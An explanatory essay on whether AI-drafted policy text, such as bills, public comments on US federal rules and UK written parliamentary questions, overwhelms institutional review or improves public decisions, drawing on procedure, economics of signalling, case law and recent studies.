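# AI-Drafted Policy Text: Does More Text Swamp Scrutiny or Improve Decisions?

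## How policy text is written and checked

Policy text is any document that contributes to a public decision, such as a bill, an amendment, a proposed regulation, a memo to a minister, a parliamentary question or a citizen's response to a consultation. Officials, legislators, lobbyists and members of the public now use language models to write it. A draft that used to take a week can take minutes, but it still needs scrutiny, which means that someone reads it to check for errors and assess its effects and merit before a decision. An institution's review capacity is the skilled reading time it has for scrutiny in a given period. If text grows faster than review capacity, each document gets less attention or some documents wait longer. Some people expect this to make public decisions worse. Others expect better drafts, and useful contributions from people who could not make them before.

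Developers build a language model by training a program on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then training it further to follow instructions. When a user asks for a bill that bans some chemical from food packaging, the model writes the draft one fragment at a time, basing each on the request and the text so far. The training text includes statutes, so the draft has definitions, numbered sections and an effective date. Many products can also search the web or read attached documents, which helps with accuracy. But the draft may still cite a statute that doesn't exist or include a section that doesn't do what the user wanted. A wrong clause reads as smoothly as a right one, so readers lose the warning that clumsy drafting used to give them.

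### A bill in the US House of Representatives

A bill usually starts in a member's office as an idea from the member, a constituent or a lobbyist, who may also supply wording. Staff send a request to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, the House drafting office, whose lawyers prepare bills and amendments for members. Burke, in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told House appropriators in 2025 that the office's mission is to help the House achieve "clear, faithful, and coherent expressions of legislative policies". "Faithful" means faithful to the member's aim, so the lawyers check whether the text would achieve that aim when combined with existing statutes, but they don't judge the aim itself. Much of this checking happens in joint drafting sessions, where staff also learn to tell their member whether a bill achieves its goal.

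A member can skip the legal check. The office, whose workload has grown sharply, recently opened a "formatting only" track, which puts clients' own text into proper form without legal review. Burke reasons that proposals serve a variety of legitimate goals and that not every client wants the full service. Drafts that already look like bills are probably the most likely to take this track, and language models produce such drafts.

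Once the member introduces the bill, it goes to the committee responsible for its subject. Committee members and their staff are the main check on the bill's merit and effects. They can hold hearings and then amend the text in a markup session. Most bills stop there. If a bill reaches the floor, the Rules Committee normally decides which further amendments the House will consider. Burke gives the example of the 2025 defence authorisation bill. The Armed Services Committee approved a 1,008-page version by 57 votes to 1. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments at the Rules Committee, the House agreed to 338, and the version it passed ran to 1,484 pages. The additional 476 pages, about a third of the final text, were added after the specialist committee had voted. The floor vote is a blunt check, since a member can only accept or reject the whole bill. The Senate must then pass the same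 text before the president can sign it.

### A US federal rule

Congress leaves much of the detail of the law to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which issue rules with legal force. Agencies issue the vast majority of these rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (Garvey, *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*, 2017). Agency staff write a proposal and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must state the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either its terms or its subject. The public then typically gets at least 30 days to comment (Congressional Research Service, *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, 2021). Staff read the comments, change the proposal if they see reason to, and publish the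 final rule with their replies to the comments.

Besides the agency's own staff, the White House and the courts can review a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* describes executive orders that require covered agencies to send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before they become final. The office checks them against minimum standards. A person or company that the rule harms can also sue, and judges then examine whether the agency had the authority it relied on, followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons.

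Section 553, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, requires an agency to let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering "the relevant matter presented", the agency must publish a concise general statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The section does not expressly require the agency to respond to comments. Courts read that duty into it, as *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* explains. The piece is by EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental agencies. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) treats it as a familiar principle of administrative law that an agency issuing a rule must respond to the significant comments it received.

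An agency's duty to respond to comments depends largely on which ones count as "significant." In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), quoted in the National Law Review, a federal appeals court held that a comment must meet a "threshold requirement of materiality" before an agency's failure to respond to it becomes a problem. Roughly, a comment is material if it raises a point that would cast doubt on the rule if correct. An agency may therefore pass over immaterial comments, but a person or a piece of software must first go through the comments to identify them.

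Replying to commenters is courteous, but Aida argues in *Ticking the Boxes* that having to write out an answer to a critic also forces officials to test their own reasoning. On this view, the written reply under section 553 is evidence that someone thought about the comment. That evidence is weaker once a model can write the reply, even if the reply is longer and more courteous.

Agencies may skip notice and comment when they find good cause to think it "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a brief in which the Institute for Policy Integrity accuses the administration of misusing that exception to speed up deregulation. When an agency uses the exception, there may be no flood of comments, because the agency has not asked for any before acting.

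### Why comments are not votes

An agency gets its power to make a rule from a statute, and it has to defend the rule with reasons. Commenters choose to write in, so counting them is a poor way to estimate public opinion, and a thousand copies of one letter add no arguments beyond those in the first. A tip sheet for commenters on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear safety regulator, states that "one well supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters".

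The number of comments can still matter. The statute lets people submit "views" as well as data, and many rules turn partly on values. *Should Mass Comments Count?* accepts that a rulemaking is not a referendum but argues that a large volume of comments should make officials consider a proposal more carefully. It may alert them to strong resistance or a widespread misunderstanding of the proposal, and perhaps lead them to study public opinion more systematically. Machine-written comments can do more harm if volume is treated as a signal, because they can distort it. If only arguments matter, a hundred thousand generated letters just take the agency time to read.

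### A written question in the UK House of Commons

A written question is a much smaller piece of policy text, often a single sentence, which an MP puts to a minister for a written, published answer. Farrah Bhatti, the principal clerk of the Table Office, told the House of Commons Procedure Committee on 10 June that these questions are meant "to obtain information or press for action", quoting Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The MP must initiate the question, but staff may draft it and submit it through an online system called MemberHub. The clerks take it on trust that the MP has been involved. MPs can submit up to 20 questions this way on each sitting day, and the government wants to keep that limit (Self, *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions*, 2026).

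The clerks of the Table Office edit each question and check it against the House's rules, on the Speaker's authority. They look for duplicates, questions about matters outside the minister's responsibility, and claims without a factual basis. Bhatti's colleague Nick Beech gave the committee the example of a question asking how much a department had spent on funding terrorism. Under the rules, the clerks must ask the MP what grounds there are for thinking that the department funds terrorism. A question asking whether the department had given money to a particular organisation might have been accepted. Querying a question with the MP before publication is called carding, and the clerks now do it far less often than they used to. They sometimes card a question because they do not understand it, as Beech had done the morning he spoke to the committee, when he did not know enough about how springs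 are manufactured to follow an MP's question.

After publication, the question goes to a government department, where officials draft the answer. They work from the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024), which tells them to answer the question asked instead of reciting existing policy lines, and to check the reply for accuracy. They may decline if an answer would cost more than £850. The minister is accountable for the answer, must correct any error at the earliest opportunity, and should offer to resign after knowingly misleading Parliament. Ministers decide how closely to read the answers issued in their name. In the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 24 June, Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, said that he saw and signed off every answer when he was a Home Office minister.

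Nobody outside government checks the answer before the MP receives it. The Table Office has no authority over answers. In *Parliamentary questions*, a comparison of legislatures written for the Northern Ireland Assembly, McCaffrey (2026) found no mechanism in the Commons to compel a minister to reply. A dissatisfied MP can ask a follow-up question, complain in the chamber or apply for a debate. *Procedure Committee proposes overhaul of the Written Parliamentary Questions system* (House of Commons Procedure Committee, 2026) keeps MPs fully responsible for the content of their questions, and ministers for the content of their answers, when the text is written with AI.

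### Two kinds of flood

Submissions can strain an institution when there are more of them or when each one is harder to deal with. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) calls an increase in number "quantitative flooding" and an increase in complexity, including length, "qualitative flooding". The paper studies surges that AI causes and collects 84 suspected cases, but both kinds of strain can occur without AI.

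The usual example of quantitative flooding is a mass comment campaign, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send an agency many similar comments on one proposal. An extreme case of qualitative flooding comes from the German social courts, where some letters in the AI-assisted claims that Schmitz and colleagues describe ran to more than 4,000 pages. US rulemaking gets both kinds. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) reports that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new or specific information, while well-resourced interest groups tend to send very long comments that seem intended to fill the record with material for later lawsuits.

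A cap on the number of submissions per person does not prevent a 4,000-page letter, a point Schmitz and colleagues make in more general terms. The three procedures also differ in how exposed they are to large numbers of submissions and to long ones. Written questions have to be short, so the Commons has to worry mainly about how many arrive. A federal agency has to worry about both number and length. A long technical comment probably takes more work to handle than a batch of identical letters, because software can group the letters quickly, while any page of the comment might contain the significant point that a court will later ask about.

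### What "better decisions" could mean

The claim that AI-drafted text improves or degrades public decisions can mean several things, and all the available measures are imperfect.

One meaning is that scrutiny catches more errors. Ministers publish corrections to their answers, and legislatures pass amendments to repair faulty statutes, but outsiders can count only the mistakes that someone noticed. A rise in corrections could therefore mean sloppier drafting or more careful checking. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment in which they plant known errors in a draft and record how many the reviewers find.

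Another is that decision-makers take up good arguments. Researchers can check this by comparing a proposed rule with the comments and the final version. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro did this for US regulations that had attracted a lot of public attention. Agencies responded readily to requests for clarification, made substantive changes less often, and were least likely to give way when comments challenged a rule's legal foundation. Yet those legal challenges drew much more detailed replies than other comments. The length of an agency's reply is therefore a poor guide to whether the comment changed anything, since the agency may be preparing for court.

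In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a study of public pressure on agencies, Judge-Lord found that agencies were much more likely to address concerns about distributive justice when commenters raised them, and more likely still when more people did. This is evidence that comments affect how agencies justify their policies, but it does not by itself show that the policies changed or that the arguments deserved to win.

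A third possible test is whether a rule survives in court. Judge-Lord cites earlier work in which courts were more likely to uphold policies with high levels of participation. Comments may have improved those rules, but agencies may also have taken more care with rules they knew were controversial. A foolish rule can also survive because nobody sued, or because judges, who rule on legality, found it lawful.

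Another measure is timeliness. UK departments have a standard of answering 85% of written questions on time, and the House of Commons Procedure Committee monitors their performance. The committee describes the deadline for an ordinary question as five working days after an MP tables it, but Bhatti told the committee that the five days run from the formal date for answer, which makes it about seven from tabling. For US rules, *Following the Yellow Brick Road*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, gives a range of one to 13 years and an average of about four. Speed can also come at the expense of the other measures, since a department can score perfectly on timeliness by sending empty answers before the deadline.

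The volume of text is far easier to measure than its quality. The Procedure Committee can report that the government answered 80,810 written questions in 2025, but someone would have to read the answers to judge how many were accurate and useful.

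## The case that cheap drafting overwhelms scrutiny

Most of the argument that AI-drafted text will make public decisions worse is older than language models. The argument is roughly that when drafting takes almost no effort, institutions receive more and longer documents, while their capacity to review them stays about the same. Readers also lose a clue about what to read first, because the effort behind a document no longer shows how much it matters to its author. In US rulemaking, the law also stops officials from skipping submissions. Each document therefore gets less attention, and reviewers miss more errors and more good ideas. Some of these steps have much better support than others.

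### Cheap to write, expensive to read

Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes the falling cost of drafting in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*. He asked an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, whether his house was in a fair band for council tax, the UK's local property tax. The agent replied that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but he believes that with one click, and for about 12p, it would have compared floor areas and past sale prices, written a far better appeal than he could and submitted it.

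Loosemore thinks many public services can cope only because they are slow and confusing enough to put off people with valid claims. AI agents remove this friction, which is the time, money or effort a person must spend to make a submission. He expects much of the extra demand to be entirely legitimate, and thinks it could still swamp services.

Findings about tax appeals may not fully apply to policy text, because a successful appeal saves the appellant money, while one more comment on a proposed rule rarely changes anything for the person who sends it. Easier drafting may therefore attract fewer new commenters than new appellants. This applies less to companies and campaign groups, which often have a lot at stake in a rule.

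Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He added that recipients bear most of the cost of information, and suggested that his friends include their reading time in the price of their newspaper. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts from the essay.

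If someone generates a 40-page consultation response in five minutes, an official who reads it at two minutes a page will spend 80 minutes on it.

Simon's comparison works only if the supply of lettuce, here review capacity, does not grow, and that assumption is the least documented step in the argument. *Robotic rulemaking*, a 2023 Brookings essay, refers to "limited agency resources" but gives no staffing figures. The assumption is plausible in the short run because legislative lawyers and toxicologists take years to train, but less so if software lets the existing staff check text faster.

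Simon still had some hope for human readers. His father had taught him never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman, a rule that gives a slow thinker until the next day to find the flaw in the salesman's argument. An agency facing a legal deadline may not have that much time.

### Effort as a signal

Busy readers look for clues about what deserves their time. A long handwritten letter, for example, suggests that its author cared enough to write it. Economists call such a clue a signal, and their standard account is Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which recent work such as *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) still cites. In Spence's example, employers cannot observe an applicant's ability, but they can infer something about it from a degree because able people find degrees easier to get. They could not do so if everyone could get a degree without effort.

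*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies this reasoning to personal messages. A handwritten apology is more credible than a text message because it takes more time and is harder to fake. Generative AI makes messages quicker to write and easier to fake, and readers can't reliably tell whether a model helped, especially when a person and a model wrote the message together.

The best evidence that language models break this kind of signal comes from an online job platform. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures effort by the time workers spent on an application, and signal by how informative their written proposal was. Before language models, more effort went with a stronger signal. Among applications written with the platform's AI tool, more effort went with a weaker signal, although the average signal was higher at every level of effort. Effort also became a weaker predictor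 of signal in applications written without the tool.

In the earlier period, workers completed more than three-quarters of the applications in under two minutes, including reading the job post. So even a small effort can carry useful information, and a model can remove that information by saving people just a couple of minutes.

Unlike employers, public officials are supposed to weigh a comment's argument regardless of how much effort its author put in. Agencies already gave little weight to form letters, so the loss of effort as a signal probably matters more for technical comments. Data, citations and a clear structure used to suggest that someone with relevant knowledge had worked on a submission, and an official could reasonably start with submissions that had them. Those features are now much weaker evidence of expertise.

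Readers may also be slow to adjust to AI drafting. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI. If officials behave the same way, they will keep giving polished text the attention it deserved before AI could write it.

### Filter failure

The legal part of the argument comes from Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), written long before AI could generate comments. Wagner starts by observing that most writers save readers work by cutting and organising their material, because otherwise nobody will read it. Where that incentive is weak, institutions often impose one. Appeal courts, for example, limit the pages, margins and even font size of the documents that lawyers file.

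US rulemaking has no such limits. Participants can send an agency as much as they like and bear none of the burden of reading it. Wagner calls this filter failure, borrowing the term from the writer Clay Shirky.

Court rulings add to the volume of text. A company that wants to challenge a rule in court must generally have raised the same point during the comment period, with specifics and preferably with documents, so its lawyers submit every objection they can think of. Agencies also protect themselves by writing more. The statute calls for concise explanations, but judges reject rules for explaining too little, and Wagner found no case in which they rejected one because the explanation was too long or too technical. As a result, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically publishes more than a hundred pages of replies to comments even for minor rules.

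Simon held that a new office or computer system relieves the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces. Similarly, an agency that answers long comments with a long, defensive document passes part of the burden on to everyone who has to read the rule.

Wagner's main concern is that huge technical records drive out poorly funded groups, which can't afford to read them, and leave the agency facing a well-funded industry alone. Wagner calls the result information capture, meaning that a party gains control over a rule through excessive information. This can happen unintentionally, but some parties do it on purpose. One corporate lawyer told an interviewer that the aim was "to sort of overwhelm the agency".

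One trade association's dispute with the EPA is consistent with Wagner's claim that writers cut a lot of weak material when someone makes them. The proposals and comments in the dispute filled about a foot and a half of bookshelf, but when the association went to court, it had to fit its case into 100 pages. Its representative later admitted that on many of the points it dropped, "we were just whining". This is a single recollection, and an appeal covers only part of what a comment can properly raise.

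Wagner's evidence consists mainly of case law, interviews and studies of technical pollution rules, where the excess information came from parties that could afford lawyers and consultants. Language models make long comments easier to produce for those parties, but also for the groups they used to outlast. Wagner's theory therefore predicts a larger record, but not who will dominate it.

### The price of an unanswered comment

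Wagner argues that an overloaded agency cannot protect itself by skipping the less promising submissions, because the law requires it to consider everything it receives. The agency has to reply only to significant comments, but it cannot know in advance how strictly judges will apply that duty.

A case about air pollution shows how one inadequate response to public comments can jeopardise a rule. The EPA had proposed a single plan to cut ozone-forming pollution that drifts from 23 states into their neighbours. It chose the required controls by finding the point where further spending would do little more to improve air quality. Some commenters wrote that the agency would have to redo its modelling if it took different action on the states' own plans. The EPA's final rule kept the plan in force for the remaining states if any dropped out, but did not explain why the same controls would still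 be cost-effective. Court orders then removed 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions that the plan targeted.

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the EPA's plan for the challengers while their lawsuit continued. The majority thought the challengers would probably win because the EPA had given "no reasoned response" to the concern. The agency published a fuller explanation after the oral argument, but the Court could not consider it because the Clean Air Act limits judges to the reasons an agency gave when it issued the rule.

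Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the comments had barely raised the issue. The closest one was a single sentence "in a sea of thousands of pages of comments", and its complaint was about the order in which the EPA was making its decisions. The agency had received hundreds of comments and published nearly 1,100 pages of replies. Even the challengers' lawyers did not cite the sentence until their reply brief.

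If Barrett read the record correctly, officials can hardly skim anything, since any sentence might later lead a court to block a rule. The majority, however, held that the EPA's provision for states dropping out showed it understood the concern, and that the agency then sidestepped it. On that view, the agency needed a better answer more than extra reading time. The order was also temporary and rested on a prediction about who would win.

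Agency lawyers still have good reason to take it as a warning. Notice & Comment's *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, a commentary posted the same day, argues that the majority went out of its way to be generous to the commenters while holding the government to a higher standard of clarity. It adds that the Supreme Court now seems to take for granted that agencies must answer significant comments.

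This step in the argument applies mainly to rulemaking. A US House committee can let a bill lapse without reading it, and a UK minister can give an MP an empty answer without risking a court suspending a policy over it.

### The forecast from 2023

*Robotic rulemaking*, published by Brookings when ChatGPT was only months old, describes asking the chatbot for several paragraphs opposing a Department of Labor proposal. The result was comparable to a letter from a mass comment campaign, and the chatbot easily turned it into a letter of support.

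The essay's main prediction was that the software agencies use to group similar comments would fail when a language model expressed one idea in many different ways. Staff would then face many differently worded comments, each of which might contain something significant. Brookings expected this to slow rulemaking and noted that it might appeal to people who wanted to obstruct the process.

Brookings also warned of a "pooling equilibrium", the game theory term for when honest and dishonest senders look the same, so the recipient treats them the same. Agencies might come to assume that any comment could be fake and discount all of them. That would fail people with something real to say, and the law does not allow agencies to dismiss comments wholesale. Even software that reliably detected AI text would not solve the problem, because the law only requires that a person submit the comment, regardless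 of who or what drafted it.

The Brookings essay was reassuring about the cruder fear that bots would crash the system. The federal comment website asks users to prove they are human and limits automated submissions to 500 an hour. That still allows 12,000 a day, which are much easier to store than to read. Brookings conceded that a large number of authentic, varied and substantive comments would break no rules and could sharply increase agencies' workloads.

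### A worked model

A small model makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. It is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any real institution.

Suppose that an office has C minutes of review to share equally over n documents. A share q of the documents contain an error. The chance that a reviewer misses the error in one of those documents is

exp(−C/(nT))

where T is a number of minutes that sets how slowly reviewers find errors. After T minutes of reading, a reviewer still has a 37% chance of having missed the error, and after twice as long, 14%. The first few minutes are therefore the most productive. The expected number of missed errors is q × n × exp(−C/(nT)).

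Let C be 2,000 minutes, T 10 minutes and q 20%. With 100 documents, each gets 20 minutes, and reviewers miss 2.7 of the 20 errors. With 300 documents, each gets less than seven minutes, and reviewers miss 30.8 of the 60 errors. Tripling the number of documents leads to more than eleven times as many missed errors, because there are three times as many errors and each is almost four times as likely to be missed. To get back to 2.7 missed errors by hiring alone, the office would need about 9,300 minutes of review time, more than four and a half times what it has.

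The office would catch about 29 errors instead of 17, so anyone who judged it by the number of corrections might conclude that scrutiny had improved.

Skipping documents would not help if they all looked alike. Reviewers who gave 100 documents the full 20 minutes each and ignored the other 200 would miss about 43 errors, which is worse than if they divided their time among all 300. For skipping to help, they need some clue about which documents are likely to contain errors, and the effort put into a document may once have been such a clue.

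AI could also change T and q:

| Case | Documents | T (minutes) | Share with an error | Errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | 10 | 20% | 2.7 |
| More text | 300 | 10 | 20% | 30.8 |
| More text, faster checking | 300 | 3.3 | 20% | 8.1 |
| More text, faster checking, cleaner drafts | 300 | 3.3 | 6.7% | 2.7 |

If reviewers find errors three times as fast, they undo most but not all of the damage, because there are still 60 errors to find. If AI also cuts the share of documents with errors to a third, losses return to their original level. But if AI-written drafts take more work to check, as some drafting lawyers complain, T rises and the losses grow. Studies of overloaded reviewers are a better guide than this formula to how quickly real people's accuracy falls.

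The same formula works for useful proposals if T describes how slowly reviewers recognise one. Suppose that 10% of documents contain a useful proposal and T is again 10 minutes. Reviewers find 8.6 of the 10 proposals in a pile of 100 documents and 14.6 of the 30 in a pile of 300. They miss about half of the proposals in the larger pile but find more in total.

This assumes that the share of documents with something useful in them stays at 10%. If it falls below about 5.9%, the office gets fewer useful proposals from the larger pile than it did from the smaller one. The original 100 documents contained ten, so this happens if fewer than about eight of the 200 additional documents have anything useful in them.

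More AI-drafted text can bring many more missed errors and also more good ideas. Which matters more depends on the type of document. A mistake in a comment that the agency rejects does little harm beyond taking up a reader's time, whereas a mistake in a bill can become law if nobody catches it. The case that easier drafting overwhelms scrutiny therefore depends on how much text is added, how many errors and useful ideas it contains, and how fast reviewers can find them.

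## The case that more text is harmless or useful

People who worry that easier drafting with AI will overwhelm scrutiny see the effort of writing as a useful barrier. Those who aren't worried tend to give one of two reasons. Some think the barrier kept out many people with something worth saying, so decisions should improve as it falls. Others think the amount of text never had much influence on decisions, and expect most of the extra text to have as little effect as most of the old.

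### Who gives up

The participation argument draws on the theory of administrative burden, which helps explain why people miss out on services they are entitled to. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the work of completing forms and providing supporting documents. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of being at an official's mercy.

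Someone who wants to comment on a federal rule faces similar obstacles. They have to hear about the proposal, which is harder without a trade association or a lawyer to watch for it. Then they have to work out what it would change for them and write something an agency will take seriously. They may also feel that the process is meant for lawyers.

Burdens that seem trivial to the official who designed a form can still put people off. Moynihan and colleagues cite research in behavioural economics finding that people give too much weight to immediate effort compared with later benefits, and tend to stick with what they already have. Almost everyone eligible for Social Security, the US state pension, receives it, but only about two-thirds of eligible people get food stamps, which require them to prove that they are poor enough. In one experiment, researchers sent students a list of suitable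 colleges, the real cost of each and a voucher for free applications. Low-income students who got the packet were 46% more likely than a control group to attend a selective college. The packet didn't change students' qualifications, so the earlier burdens had been keeping out people who qualified.

Moynihan and colleagues don't think administrative burdens are bad in themselves, because many serve legitimate purposes, such as separating eligible from ineligible applicants. But the same form is harder for some people than for others. In *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) call burdens a key source and consequence of inequality.

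An invented example shows when effort is a good screen for comments. An agency proposes a rule on staffing in care homes. A chain of homes with its own lawyer can write a usable comment in two hours and would spend up to ten to be heard. A night nurse has noticed that the rule would leave some wards without cover. She would need 20 hours, mostly to find and understand the proposal, but would spend at most six. A third person, who vaguely dislikes regulation, would also need 20 hours but would spend at most two.

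| Time saved by AI | Chain needs | Nurse needs | Third person needs | Who comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | Chain |
| 75% | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 5 hours | Chain and nurse |
| 95% | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour | All three |

Without AI, the effort of writing keeps out both the nurse and the person who has nothing to add. A moderate reduction in effort lets in only the nurse, while a very large one lets in everybody. This assumes that people with more to say also care more about saying it, which is plausible but often false. The example also shows why both sides can be right about effort, which indicates how much a writer cares but is at least as informative about whether the writer has a lawyer.

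### What AI help gives a commenter

Language models could lower all three burdens. Schmitz and colleagues match each one to a task AI agents can do, such as explaining a regulation in plain language, drafting legal text or making tiresome follow-up calls. They also cite a Boston app for requesting city services, which led to a 33% increase in reports. In most of the suspected AI-driven surges they collected, the extra submissions came from ordinary users acting in good faith.

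The most direct test for rulemaking is a survey experiment in *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026). Participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, one group with help from a language model and a control group without it. Participants at every level of education found writing easier with the model, and reviewers rated the assisted comments higher whatever the writer's education. But the model did not make participants feel they understood the policy better. Education remained the best predictor of how well they felt they understood it, according to Arsenault and Kreps's blog post about the study.

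In the theory's terms, the model reduced compliance costs but left learning costs roughly unchanged. It helped more and less educated people by similar amounts, so it didn't close the gap between them. Arsenault and Kreps think the improvement may still matter more for the less educated, because it could make their comments good enough for officials to take seriously. That seems right if officials have such a threshold. However, reviewers may have rewarded polish, which is a poor guide to substance once anyone can get it from a chatbot.

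In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and used a language model to label who wrote each one and whether it was technical, for instance because it cited a statute or addressed a specific provision. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals was technical. This supports the participation argument, since ordinary commenters evidently include a fair number of people with specialised knowledge.

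Spangher and colleagues then asked several models to comment on proposals from 558 rulemakings and compared the results with human comments. Between 65% and 82% of the models' stylistic features matched those of some human comment, but only 18% to 30% of their claims did. Procedural points made up 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims, against 16% of people's. Arguments from experience made up 0.8%, against 5.8% for people, and outright opposition to proposals made up 5%, against 30%. Telling a model to write as, say, a labour union changed its stance more than its arguments. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other comments helped it more than giving it a persona did.

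A model's claim can be good even if no human commenter made it, so a low match rate doesn't prove that the comments were bad. The newest model in the test was GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, and current models may do better. Still, the models had no one's personal knowledge to draw on. A nurse can supply that knowledge by describing what happens on her ward at 3 a.m., but if she only asks the model to object to the rule, the agency will probably get a polished comment about procedure.

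Learning how the regulatory process works may be the harder problem. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Role of Technology in Public Participation in the Regulatory Process* summarises an event where one participant suggested that a lack of technology was not the main obstacle for ordinary people. The legal process is long and complicated, and companies have been through it many times.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies provide a chatbot that explains each proposal and cites the underlying documents. It would then ask people how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer. It could also help people realise when they have no relevant objection, which would leave fewer comments to read. The chatbot might play down the costs of the agency's own proposal, so Caputo suggests outside checks on samples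 of its answers.

### Legislators without staff

The same reasoning extends to elected members who have to write policy text with little help. Caputo notes that even in the US Congress, members have small personal staffs that can study only a few issues in depth. Many US state legislators work part-time alongside another career, and some in South Dakota and Kansas already use AI to draft bills. For them, learning costs are the hours spent finding out how an existing statute works, and compliance costs are the hours spent drafting a change to it in the proper form. Members with seniority or friendly lobbyists can get others to do this work. A lobbyist who supplies the wording may expect something in return, so a member who can draft alone may be more independent.

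Opposition members have less help than ministers, who have whole departments to write for them. This imbalance is a reasonable argument for the heavy questioning that opposition MPs in the UK defend. If a model helps one of them find a gap in a department's published figures and ask about it, scrutiny of the government has improved, even though officials have more questions to answer.

The participation argument is weaker for bills than for comments or questions, because a mistake in a bill can become law. Staff who start with a document that already looks finished may also skip the drafting sessions with lawyers.

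### Organised interests have the same tools

One objection is that AI will help companies and lobby groups at least as much as nurses. These organisations can pay for better systems, run them for longer and employ people who know what to ask for. In tests by Spangher and colleagues, models addressed 78% to 99% of the provisions in a proposal, while all the human commenters together addressed 46%. A law firm can now cheaply put an objection to every clause on record. Groups can also use models to fake grassroots support. Judge-Lord warned that if narrow private interests are behind most public pressure campaigns, the campaigns could tilt policy further towards concentrated economic power.

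Caputo replies that people who comment on rule after rule start from a much higher baseline, so the marginal benefit of AI may still go to ordinary participants. In the care home example, AI saves the chain an hour and a half on a comment it would have submitted anyway, while the nurse, who would otherwise have stayed silent, gets a comment into the record.

Past campaigns lend some support to this case. Brookings' *More than spam* found that environmental groups ran large, frequent letter campaigns at the EPA, including one by the Natural Resources Defense Council that produced 254,008 comments in favour of President Obama's plan to cut power station emissions. Industry campaigns tended to be much smaller, and their organisers were less likely to identify themselves. Cheap letters therefore add little for advocacy groups, which could already produce them in bulk, but a cheap technical comment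 could be worth much more to a small group that has never been able to afford one.

The reply is convincing about who gets to take part but less so about who has influence. Companies often hold the cost and engineering data that a rule depends on, and a model can't give the nurse access to it. The other reason for staying calm about AI-drafted text is that the number of comments may have little effect on decisions. If so, it also matters less than it seems whether more people like the nurse write.

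### Volume seldom decided anything

Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who read and answered public comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. They describe the few substantive comments in very large rulemakings as a relatively weak signal that the total can mask. The Technology Policy Institute's *Does It Matter if Millions of People Send Comments to the FCC?* argues on constitutional grounds that adding up the public's preferences is Congress's job, and that an expert agency would do it badly by counting letters.

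Federal rulemakings also rarely attract 100,000 comments, according to Marcum and Paine, although large totals are becoming more common. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* found that letter campaigns at the EPA brought in an average of 10,487 submissions, but the median was 408. The letters mostly expressed support or opposition. Comments from companies and organisations were more likely to contain legal or scientific detail, and one consumer group sent 16 pages of data and recommendations. The Center also found that campaigns did not lead to substantive changes in final rules.

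Some agencies already cope with repetition by using software to group identical letters. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged the government to give every agency this kind of software. The Conference chose not to take a position on how much the number of copies should count.

Federal agencies have absorbed steep growth in public comments before and kept making rules. Marcum and Paine counted an average of about 46,000 published comments a year on the main federal website from 2000 to 2007, and 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015. The early figures are patchy because agencies joined the site gradually, but the sixfold rise came before ChatGPT was released.

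Until September 2026, a person could raise the comment total shown on Regulations.gov without writing extra comments. Anyone who attached a file could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to the count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tried this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the total went from 310 to over a million by the next day, so an agency that decided by headcount would have been very easy to fool.

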